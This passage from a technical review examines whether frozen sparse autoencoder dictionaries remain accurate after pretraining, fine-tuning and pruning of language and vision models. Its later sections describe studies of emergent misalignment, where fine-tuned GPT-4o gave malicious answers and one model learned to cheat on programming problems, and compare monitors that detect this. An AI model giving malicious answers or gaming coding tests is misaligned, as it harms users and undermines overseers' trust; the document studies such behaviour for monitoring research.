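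The run divides into three phases. During initialisation and warm-up, token-level latents exist even in the untrained network, and most other latents fire on what looks like noise. In the emergent phase, concept-level latents begin to form. The paper's examples of this phase come from checkpoints 15 to 21 (steps 5,000 to 11,000 of 143,000, or roughly 3 to 8% of the run). In the convergent phase, both kinds of latent settle into stable meanings.

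Within these phases, the 256 latents that the researchers sampled at random followed three patterns:

- Maintaining: the latent fires on the same token from beginning to end.
- Shifting: the latent moves from one token to a different token, or to a broader concept.
- Grouping: a latent that began as noise comes to fire on one token or on a coherent group of them.

A label written early would stay accurate only under the first pattern. Meaning can also change in ways that are less obvious than a complete shift. One latent at first fired on the word "firm" in all its senses, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end its strongest examples were all about companies. An early label of "the word firm" would now be too broad, even though all of those examples would still contain the word.

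It is harder to tell how much of the shifting happened in the language model, because an SAE that continues training can reassign a latent to a different feature even though the model still represents the old one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an SAE selects from a large pool of possible features and that two training runs on identical activations select different ones. Tracking also became unstable early in the smaller GPT-2 model's training, when nearly all activations pointed in almost the same direction for a brief period before separating again. They call this feature collapse. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for study, not an engineering test of whether particular features persist.

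### Directions that move after the meaning has settled

A second measurement doesn't depend on anyone's reading of examples. For each latent, Xu and colleagues took the passages that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint (25 in most of their analyses). They then went back to each earlier checkpoint and calculated

M(t) = average similarity among these passages − average similarity among random passages

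where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activations. M(t) was high from the start for token-level latents. For concept-level latents it usually began low, rose gradually and levelled off. Since the passages come from the final checkpoint, the measure covers only features that survived. A concept that the model learned early and then lost would have no curve.

Drift was measured by comparing each latent's decoder direction during training with its direction at the end. The cosine similarities were widely spread and mostly low early in training, then moved towards 1. Individual latents typically changed little at first, turned rapidly during the emergent phase and then settled close to their final direction.

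Xu and colleagues then marked the point at which each latent was "formed", meaning that it had acquired its final meaning. Many directions continued to move after this point and settled fully only late in training. The pattern was similar in the other models and in four deeper layers of Pythia-410M. For a frozen dictionary, this movement is readout misalignment. The results are presented as graphs, without average angles for each stage, so they show that formed latents moved but not how much accuracy a frozen dictionary would have lost.

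Xu and colleagues tested whether the chain itself had produced the pattern, since early dictionaries might have used up the available latents and left later ones little room for new features. They ran the chain backwards, starting from an SAE for the final checkpoint and retraining it on earlier and earlier ones. Features formed and aligned in much the same way, which makes this explanation unlikely.

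Running the chain backwards does not rule out the simpler explanation that some of the late movement comes from continued SAE training. Decoder directions can drift whenever an SAE keeps training, even if the model doesn't change. Between step 23,000 and the end of the run, the dictionary trained on roughly 350 million more tokens, which is more than the first SAE had in total. The drift can't have been large, because the directions stayed close to their final values in this period. But formed latents also moved fairly little by then, and drift could account for some of that movement. A suitable control would be to retrain an SAE the same number of times on one unchanging checkpoint and measure how far its directions move.

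### Crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the chain because it trains on several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders with 16,384 latents to the middle layer of three models with about 1 billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints at which either accuracy or the activations had changed markedly. They tested the models on subject–verb agreement, where a model has to prefer "The farmer is" to "The farmer are".

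For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. A latent with the shares (0, 1, 0) affects agreement only at the second of three checkpoints.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens. Most of the important latents mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many mattered at only one. A latent for compound nouns in scientific writing had all of its effect at 4 billion tokens, while one for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion. A developer who checks a dictionary only when a model's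 test scores change could therefore miss changes in how the model produces the same scores.

BLOOM shows how features can merge. After 6 billion training tokens, it had separate latents for some grammatical roles in particular languages, such as one for the main verb in English. By 341 billion tokens, more of the latents that mattered for agreement were shared by several languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet, although accuracy was already similar at 55 billion. A label such as "English main verb" would become too narrow if its feature merged with its counterparts in other languages.

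The length of a latent's decoder vector, a common measure of its presence in each checkpoint, sometimes predicted its importance poorly. Bayazit and colleagues removed latents one at a time and recorded which checkpoint's performance fell more. In one early comparison on Pythia, relative decoder length had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the effect of removal, compared with 0.93 for their own measure. The gap was smaller in most other comparisons, and in a few, decoder length did slightly better.

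The study has two limitations as evidence about drift. First, the crosscoders reconstructed the last checkpoint least accurately. Replacing Pythia's activations with the reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion, so the comparison may be missing some of the finished model's features. Second, the checkpoints are very far apart. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens comes only 1.4% of the way through Pythia's run, so the results show that features appeared and disappeared at some point in the remaining 98.6%, but not whether they did so near the end.

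A latent's role can also change during pretraining while the activation stays the same. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the last matrix in the network, which converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. It applied two readouts to the activation that Pythia-1B produced at step 1,000 after "The keys to the cabinet". The readout from step 1,000 wrongly scored "is" above "are", and the readout from the end of training scored "are" above "is". In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most strongly between 0.4 and 1.1% of the way through training. A label that describes a feature's effect on the output would be especially unreliable in that period.

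### One fixed dictionary against independent ones

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) tests an old dictionary, unchanged, on a later version of the model, which neither SAE-Track nor a crosscoder does. The model is a small image classifier with 12 layers. The researchers saved it repeatedly over 300 passes through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At each saved point and each layer, they trained an SAE with 960 latents on the activation of a special token that summarises the whole image.

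They compared two of these points in two ways. The fixed test applies the SAE from the first point, unchanged, to the activations at the second, and checks whether a latent still ranks the same images highest. The independent test uses the SAE trained at the second point and finds the latent that ranks the images most similarly to the original latent. Both scores are rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

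Järve and colleagues explain that a latent can score low on the fixed test because its feature has disappeared, or because the feature has rotated or split and is still present but no longer detected by the old latent. The independent test helps separate these cases. If a latent scores 0.2 on the fixed test and 0.9 on the independent one, the feature has probably survived and the dictionary is stale. If both scores are 0.2, the feature may be gone, or the second SAE may have failed to find it. A high fixed score with a low independent one would mean that the old latent still works but the new dictionary has no close equivalent.

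For their main analysis, Järve and colleagues keep only the higher of the two scores. This suits their aim of following features wherever they go, but it hides the difference between the scores, which would indicate staleness. The independent score also has an advantage because it is the best of up to 960 comparisons, and some fairly good matches will occur by chance.

The combined score shows features migrating between layers, meaning that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect changes during training. Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers, by about two and a half layers on average where it was strongest. Migration towards deeper layers was rare, never involving more than about 4% of the latents from any one starting point. A dictionary normally covers only one layer, so a feature that migrates can become harder for it to detect even if the model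 represents the feature more clearly in another layer.

Deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. This network saw the same 1,000 classes throughout training, which may explain why the result differs from those of Masip and colleagues and Si and Qin, who found the greatest damage or change in the late layers of image networks that were learning new tasks. "Stable" here also means only that a latent stays near one layer. It can still rotate within that layer, as long as a new SAE finds it again.

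### Seed noise as the floor for drift

Seed noise affects the independent test and any other comparison between separately trained dictionaries. SAE training starts from random values, and different starting values lead to different dictionaries even if the activations are identical. If half the latents have no match in the dictionary for a later version of the model, a researcher can't attribute this to drift without knowing how many would also lack a match if the model had stayed the same.

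Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two SAEs share when only their random seeds differ. They trained both SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each and the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if it was the same whether latents were matched by encoder or decoder directions, and if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less).

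Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States court cases, and the closest latent in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it.

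A comparison between model versions should be read against the match rate between seeds. Suppose that 42% of latents match between two seeds on the old model, and 21% match between a dictionary for the old model and one for the new. Then about half of the latents that could be expected to match still did (21/42). The result doesn't show that 79% of the features changed, because 58% of latents don't match even between seeds on the same model. The estimate of half assumes that latents which reappear across seeds are as likely to drift as the others, but they might be more stable. If 40% matched between the old and new models, the drift would be too small to distinguish from chance without many more seeds.

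The floor depends on the design of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries overlapped less when they had more latents or more latents active at once, and overlapped more with longer training. SAEs with the older ReLU design and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after 1 billion tokens of training, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A seed comparison is therefore valid only for dictionaries with the same settings.

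Training several SAEs for every model version takes a lot of compute, but one SAE is enough to partly predict which latents are stable. In the same study, a prediction based on six statistics from a single training run ranked the stable latent above the unstable one in about 87% of pairs. A drift study could use such a prediction to focus on the latents likely to be stable, because a missing match for one of those is better evidence that the model has changed.

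Giving all the dictionaries the same starting values reduces seed noise, but it can make them look more alike than the activations warrant. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. A warm start carries over more than a shared seed does, because each dictionary starts from the previous one's trained weights. This makes a latent easier to follow, but the continuity in a chain such as SAE-Track is partly a result of the method.

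Unmatched latents can still reflect real structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents which differ from seed to seed are concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across seeds. If activity is spread evenly over a plane, for example, one SAE may describe it with two perpendicular directions and another with the same two rotated by 40°, and neither is more correct. Comparing planes instead of latents would show that nothing has changed between the seeds, but it would also miss real drift within the plane, such as two features exchanging directions.

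### What aligned training changes

Another approach is to make SAE training itself more repeatable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Aligned Training* that ordinary training does not fix the relation between a latent's encoder row u and its decoder column d. They calculated the dot product u·d for the latents of several published SAEs. Many latents had values near 1, but a second group had values near 0. Latents in the first group were more likely to reappear in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

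Aligned training forces u·d to equal 1 for every latent. The optimiser adjusts a free vector a, and the encoder row is calculated from it:

u = a + [(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²] d

With d = (1, 1, 1) and a = (1, 1, 0), a·d is 2 and ‖d‖² is 3. The bracket is then −1/3, so u is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), and its dot product with d is 1. The directions of u and d can differ, and here they are about 55° apart. A stricter method makes the encoder and decoder identical, but it worsened reconstruction in the researchers' tests.

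Brzozowski and Chung tested aligned training on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries with about 4,000 latents, roughly 20% of latents never fired after ordinary training, and almost none were dead after aligned training. Aligned training also generally improved reconstruction, and it made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. The difference in similarity appeared early in training and persisted.

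It is unclear how far this lowers the floor for a drift study. The similarity graph shows the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. This average can't be converted into the proportion of shared latents that Paulo and Belrose report. Latents that never fire may keep nearly random directions, so some of the improvement could come from having fewer of them. Both models were also fixed during the tests. Aligned training should make smaller drift detectable, but nothing in its design keeps an old dictionary accurate when the model changes.

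### From pretraining to a mature model

Pretraining checkpoints show that a language model's features can move a long way without any visible change in its test scores, and that a feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes. For both reasons, users of a frozen dictionary should be cautious after any substantial update. It is much harder to infer from pretraining how fast features would move in a finished model.

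Features may settle late in training partly because the learning rate has fallen, and not only because they have found a lasting position. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds, and Järve and colleagues did the same with their image classifier. Under the continuity theorem, halving the learning rate halves the furthest a feature can move in one step. Raising the rate again for an update could therefore make the features move again.

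The data also differ. Late in pretraining, a model sees more of the mixture it has already learned from, and much of the change to a feature may cancel out from one step to the next. Developers usually update a finished model to teach it something different, such as a new subject or a new style of answering. These steps are more likely to change a feature in a consistent direction, the straight-line case in the calculation above. A small update on unfamiliar material could move some features further than a much longer period of ordinary pretraining.

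The amount of text a model has trained on is also not a simple measure of how much the model has changed. Pythia makes one update per 2 million tokens. The test-time training model TTT-E2E would make 2,000 updates on the same amount of text, although resets between texts would undo most of them.

A closer comparison would use neighbouring checkpoints from late in a run. Researchers could train several SAEs on the first checkpoint, apply each unchanged to the second, and compare the loss of accuracy with that of new SAEs trained on the second. For Pythia, two such checkpoints are 1,000 steps or about 2 billion tokens apart, which is already a large update by fine-tuning standards. Few models are suitable because most developers release only the final weights. Xu and colleagues surveyed the available models and found no intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3, but nearly a thousand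 for OLMo 2, which has 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

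## Experiments that fine-tune a model and keep its old dictionary

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a style of answering. Researchers can then compare two versions of one model without needing intermediate checkpoints, which most developers never publish. They run the same text through both versions, pass both sets of activations through the original model's dictionary, and compare the results. These experiments are closer to retraining in deployment than studies of pretraining checkpoints are, but most cover only one update, while a deployed model may receive many.

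### The first transfer tests

*SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane et al., 2024) applied dictionaries for base models to the chat versions of the same models and found that the dictionaries usually still worked. Tests of this kind measured success by how well the old dictionary reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations, and by how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstructions replaced those activations.

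Kissane and colleagues found that a base model's dictionary usually works on the chat model too, with two exceptions. One was the first generation of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. The other was a small group of extremely large activations, such as those for the marker that opens a text. These made up fewer than 1% of activations, and the old dictionary reconstructed them so badly that the researchers left them out of much of their analysis. Anyone monitoring a deployed model would still have to process those tokens.

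A smaller test in the same year used models fine-tuned for one subject. A dictionary for Mistral 7B worked almost as well on a version tuned for mathematics, and the correlation between a latent's outputs on the two models averaged 0.96. A dictionary for Gemma 2B failed on a version that had gone through instruction tuning and then training on Python code. Its FVU rose from 0.03 to about 11, even with the longest activations excluded, and the average correlation was only 0.39. About a tenth of the sampled latents still had correlations above 0.8. Some latents can therefore keep working when the dictionary as a whole fails, but an average score doesn't identify them.

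### Four small updates to Gemma 3

Later work tracked the old dictionary during fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) trained a fresh copy of the instruction-tuned, 26-layer Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and making function calls in a fixed format. Training could change every weight.

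The dictionaries were nine frozen SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection for Gemma 3. They came in three sizes, from about 16,000 to 262,000 latents, at each of layers 7, 13 and 22. After every 400 training examples, Chopra ran held-out examples of the task through the copy and compared it with the original model in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between the activations, and the other was the cosine similarity between the lists of latent outputs. These are the values at the end of training, using the largest dictionaries:

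| Task | Training examples | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Function calls | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations seem to have barely moved, while the latent outputs at layer 22 diverged strongly. For MultiNLI, the layer 22 values for activations and latent outputs correspond to angles of 16° and 56°. Layer 13's results were closer to layer 7's than to layer 22's on every task.

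On the three longer tasks, 59 to 81% of the total fall in latent similarity at layer 22 occurred before the first measurement, which was taken after 400 examples. These early changes may have been larger because Chopra used no warm-up, the usual period of smaller steps at the start of training.

Chopra then looked for the main directions in which the activations had changed. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance of the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33%. This suggests that a simple correction might undo much of the change at layer 7, but that layer 22 would need a more complicated one.

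To find out which kinds of latent the updates disturbed, Chopra shifted the original activations along the main directions of change, recorded which latents switched on or off, and had a language model sort their published labels into seven categories. At layer 22, latents for computer code were the largest group for both MultiNLI and GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task.

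This conclusion rests on very small counts, 4 of 10 latents (40%) for MultiNLI and 5 of 20 (25%) for GSM8K. There is also no comparison with the share of code latents in the whole dictionary, so chance could explain much of the result.

Another finding was that refusal training, unlike any other task, disturbed three times as many latents at layer 7 as at layer 22. This ratio comes largely from the method, which selects ten latents for every direction that stands out statistically. Three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the method selected 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The ratio therefore reflects the number of directions and does not show that refusal training affected more latents in the earlier layer.

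### How a fixed dictionary can misread

Chopra argues that because the SAE's weights never change, any change in its output reflects a change in the model. This is true in a narrow sense, since the same SAE run on the same text can only give a different output if the model's activations differ. But the size of the output change can be a poor guide to how much the model changed, and the latents whose values change may not be the ones whose features changed.

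Part of the gap in Chopra's table may be real change that the cosine between activations understates. Activations often share a large constant component that carries little information about the particular token. For example, an activation might have a constant part of length 5 and, at right angles to it, a token-specific part of length 1. If fine-tuning rotates the token-specific part by 60°, the cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.98. The Gemma Scope 2 encoder subtracts a constant offset before computing the latents. If that offset matches the constant part, the latents depend only on the token-specific parts, and the cosine between the old and new ones is 0.5.

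The dictionary can also exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose six latents have perpendicular directions, and each outputs the activation's projection onto its direction if that projection exceeds 0.5, and zero otherwise. On some token, the first latent outputs 1 and the other five output 0.52. Fine-tuning then shortens the activation by 5% without changing its direction, which might barely affect the model's later layers. The first latent now outputs 0.95, but the other five output zero because their projections fall to 0.494. The cosine between the old and new activations is exactly 1, while the cosine between the two lists of latent outputs is 0.65.

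The frozen dictionary has no latent for a newly learned feature, so the feature may not show up in the output. If its overlap with each existing latent stays below that latent's threshold, the feature appears only in the reconstruction error, which Chopra does not report.

A simple control could separate exaggeration from real change. For each token, a researcher would measure how far fine-tuning moved the activation, add a random vector of that length to the original activation, and pass the result through the SAE. If latent similarity fell as far as it did after fine-tuning, the original decline would mostly reflect the encoder's sensitivity to any disturbance. Chopra found a similar decline with all three dictionary sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary. But all three have the same kind of threshold, so they could all exaggerate the change in the same way.

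### Mathematics in Qwen, and a shift concentrated in few latents

Fine-tuning can change some of a dictionary's latents much more than others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, and applied the same frozen SAE at layer 25 before and after fine-tuning. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. When they set the most-changed latents to zero, accuracy on mathematics problems dropped quickly, but zeroing randomly chosen latents did little harm.

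They conclude that fine-tuning mainly alters a small set of latents tied to the skill. But the other three-quarters of the change lay outside the top 100, and random latents are a weak comparison. Most latents are inactive on any given text, so zeroing a random selection removes little. Even if fine-tuning had affected all latents in proportion to their strength, those that fire strongly on mathematics would tend to show large changes and also to matter for accuracy. A fairer test would zero latents that are as active as the top 100 but changed little.

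In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also gave the original model worked solutions in its prompt, without any training, and ranked the latents by how much their output changed. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Because prompting doesn't change the weights, this overlap suggests that much of the fine-tuning raised or lowered features the model already had, which a frozen dictionary can record correctly. It doesn't show what happened to the other 43.

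The researchers used this overlap to build a score that predicts which subjects fine-tuning will affect most. Across the subjects in a general knowledge test, the score correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in accuracy. The score is calculated only from the original model, so its success is not evidence that the dictionary works on the fine-tuned one. For the measurements after fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues cite the Gemma Scope paper and assume that a latent keeps its meaning, but don't test this.

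### A latent that kept its meaning in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a handful of latents in a much larger model kept their meaning after fine-tuning. They studied a side effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on code with deliberate security flaws. The OpenAI team reproduced this effect with sets of 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

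Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active on a token. They trained it on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model over 136 billion tokens of pretraining data. They then applied it unchanged to the post-trained assistant model and to versions of that assistant fine-tuned on good or bad advice, so the dictionary had to remain useful through two stages of further training.

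To find the relevant latents, the researchers first ran 44 test questions through the assistant before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose average output had risen most. Next, they added each latent's decoder direction to the original assistant's activations and measured how many answers became malicious. For the 40 latents with the largest effect, they varied how strongly the direction was added and allowed no more than 10% of answers to become incoherent, which left ten latents. Subtracting these ten directions from the misaligned models' activations also made those models less malicious.

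The strongest of the ten latents, which the team calls "toxic persona", shows how to check a label after an update. In the base model, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In the post-trained assistant, on a public collection of real conversations, it responded to offensive passages and to requests for the model to play a character without rules. Adding the latent's direction to the assistant's activations produced answers in the style of a comic villain. The label therefore still fitted both the latent's typical inputs and its effect on behaviour.

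The latent could also reveal a problem before ordinary tests did. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas malicious answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, it was more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, although that model gave no malicious answers in the main test.

This is strong evidence that ten of the 2.1 million latents still worked after fine-tuning, but it does not show how many of the others did. The search selected latents that still worked on the updated models, so it would have missed any that had gone out of date. Wang and colleagues also describe the conditions as favourable. The misbehaviour was prominent and already known, and the fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the representations to stay similar. They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders.

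### A frozen dictionary against trait directions

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used the same side effect to compare a dictionary directly with a much smaller set of chosen directions in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers to a set of test questions were misaligned.

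The monitor used seven directions in activation space, each for a trait such as honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking. Each direction was the original model's average activation under prompts that encourage the trait minus its average under prompts that discourage it. At every checkpoint, the researchers measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction, and a regression model predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. As one alternative, they trained an SAE on each original model and used its latents as the regression's input.

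They calibrated both monitors on four datasets and tested them on three others. Of 217 dangerous checkpoints, the trait directions missed 4 (1.8%). The best version of the SAE monitor missed 69 (31.8%), and other versions missed up to 41.9%. The best version also gave 50 false alarms on the 251 safe checkpoints, while the trait directions gave 5.

Staleness alone cannot explain this gap, since both monitors came from the model before fine-tuning and neither was updated. Two other explanations are more likely. The first is that the seven traits were chosen because they relate to misalignment. With seven random directions in their place, the monitor missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. A dictionary's latents cover everything the model represents, so the regression had to learn which ones mattered from only a dozen calibration runs per model. The second is that the SAE was given the average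 shift in activations, although an SAE learns to decompose the activations of single tokens.

The poor result also contrasts with the OpenAI study, in which one latent perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Wang and colleagues had selected that latent partly on the models it then separated, and most of those models were clearly misaligned or clearly aligned. Nghiem and colleagues tested on new datasets and had to classify every checkpoint, including those close to the 6% line. Their SAE was a baseline they trained themselves, and they did not search it for latents that affect behaviour. The two studies are compatible if a large frozen dictionary can contain the right latent, but finding it takes more than fitting a regression to all the latents.

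### Image models and distant domains

The subject of the new data matters as well as the amount of training. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* compares three arrangements of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space: the original CLIP with a general-purpose SAE, a LoRA-adapted CLIP with the same SAE, and the adapted CLIP with a new SAE trained on activations from the target domain.

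The old SAE became less reliable as the target images moved away from the everyday photographs in ImageNet. The decline appeared in reconstruction error, sparsity, which latents were used, and how well they distinguished classes. Accuracy on the final task also fell when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. Retraining recovered much of the lost performance.

The first two arrangements use the same dictionary, so any difference between them on the same images comes from the adaptation. The recovery in the third is harder to interpret because the new SAE is suited to both the adapted weights and the new images. Pairing the original CLIP with an SAE trained on the target domain would show how much of the benefit comes from the images alone. This matters in deployment because the data a model learns from and the data it processes often change together.

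The study gives another reason not to judge a label by a latent's strongest examples. After a shift, a latent may begin to fire weakly on all kinds of images while its strongest examples still look coherent. The proposed score therefore penalises broad firing that doesn't distinguish between classes.

### Pruning as a contrast

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero so that the model takes less compute to run. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products, which protects small weights that have strong inputs. Since pruning teaches the model no new features, any loss of accuracy in an old dictionary comes from damage to existing features.

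Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied official Gemma Scope dictionaries to pruned models. They also measured perplexity, a standard score for prediction error in which lower is better. The results for Gemma 3 1B were:

| Version | Perplexity | FVU of the old dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 822 | 0.016 | 10.4 |
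| Wanda, 50% removed | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 333 | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that an old dictionary remains usable on models pruned with Wanda, at least up to moderate levels. The dictionary did reconstruct activations well, with an FVU of 0.024. But at 50% pruning, the model's perplexity was about 500 times its original value, so it could barely predict text. Magnitude pruning at 30% gave the same FVU with about a hundredth of that perplexity. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the model, or any particular label, still works.

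L0 is a useful extra warning sign in one case. Under magnitude pruning at 50%, it fell from 11.4 to 4.5, a loss of more than half the usual latent activity, while the FVU was still only 0.077. Under Wanda at 50%, L0 barely changed, and neither measure reflected how badly the model was predicting. On Gemma 2 2B, L0 rose from 89 to 112 under Wanda at 50% and fell to 58 under magnitude pruning, so a change in either direction can be a sign of trouble.

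The FVU for Gemma 3 is probably very low because a few positions in the activation vector have very large values. Without rescaling, these can dominate the total variance, and a dictionary that reproduces them has a low FVU however poorly it reconstructs the rest. Borobia and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on the unpruned model, after rescaling every position to the same variance. These had an FVU of 0.367, despite using 64 latents per token instead of 11. With new dictionaries trained on each pruned model, the FVU fell to 0.241 at 60% Wanda pruning, so the activations had become easier to reconstruct as the model deteriorated.

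The study's main result is that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest latents had a match in the pruned model's dictionary, compared with 15% of the most frequent. This would fit the theory that common features are under more pressure, but Borobia and colleagues used one random seed as the reference for these comparisons. If both dictionaries started from the same values, a latent that rarely fires would have received little training in either, and could match because it stayed near its starting point. Between different seeds on the same model, only 1 to 4% of latents matched. Repeating the comparison across seeds would test this explanation.

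A further experiment removed latents one at a time and measured the effect on the model's output. The 100 latents with the best match after pruning and the 100 with the worst had almost equal effects, differing by at most 1.2%. A stable direction therefore doesn't indicate that a latent matters, and keeping only the stable latents could discard important ones.

### Why the results differ

The number of training examples is a poor measure of how much an update changes a model. Fifty examples of function calls changed Gemma 3's latent outputs noticeably, whereas the GPT-4o dictionary still had useful latents after the whole of post-training. The type of training doesn't reliably predict whether a dictionary will remain usable either, since instruction tuning left most of the dictionaries tested in 2024 usable but not the one for the first Gemma 2B. Comparing the old and new activations directly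 is safer. For the first Gemma 2B, the average cosine between them was only 0.66, which was a clear warning. Chopra's results show that even a value above 0.96 can be misleading unless the researcher first subtracts the component that all activations share.

The choice of test data can make the same dictionary look better or worse. The 2024 tests on subject-specific models used general text of the kind the dictionaries had trained on. Using familiar text isolates the effect of the new weights, but it leaves out the Python code and mathematics that people would use those models for. Chopra tested on the task itself, where changes are likely to be largest. A dictionary that passes on general text could still fail on the material that prompted the update. Running the original model on the same material provides a baseline, because a dictionary can perform poorly on unfamiliar text even if no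 weights have changed.

Layer matters because each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the activation at layer 22 contains the changes from all earlier layers. This fits the steep decline at Chopra's late layer. The encouraging GPT-4o results and the reconstruction scores for pruned models both come from a middle layer, so they may not hold near the output.

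The place within a layer also makes a difference. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda. They then compared the frozen dictionaries for layer 12 with new ones trained on the pruned model:

| Activations | Variance explained, frozen | Variance explained, retrained | Difference |
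|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.016 |
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 | 0.057 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.750 | 0.119 |

The layer adds two contributions to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The difference between the frozen and retrained dictionaries, which estimates staleness, was more than seven times as large for the MLP output as for the residual stream. One reason could be that the stream also carries contributions from every earlier layer, so damage to one component is a smaller part of the whole.

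Absolute scores are hardly comparable between studies. Gupte and colleagues' figures imply an FVU of 0.133 for the residual stream at layer 12, while Borobia and colleagues report 0.373 for the same layer of the same model, with the same pruning method and the same share of weights removed. The two groups used different data and set-ups, and Borobia and colleagues' dictionary already had an FVU of 0.267 on the unpruned model. To measure staleness, a study has to compare the old and new versions of a model in the same set-up.

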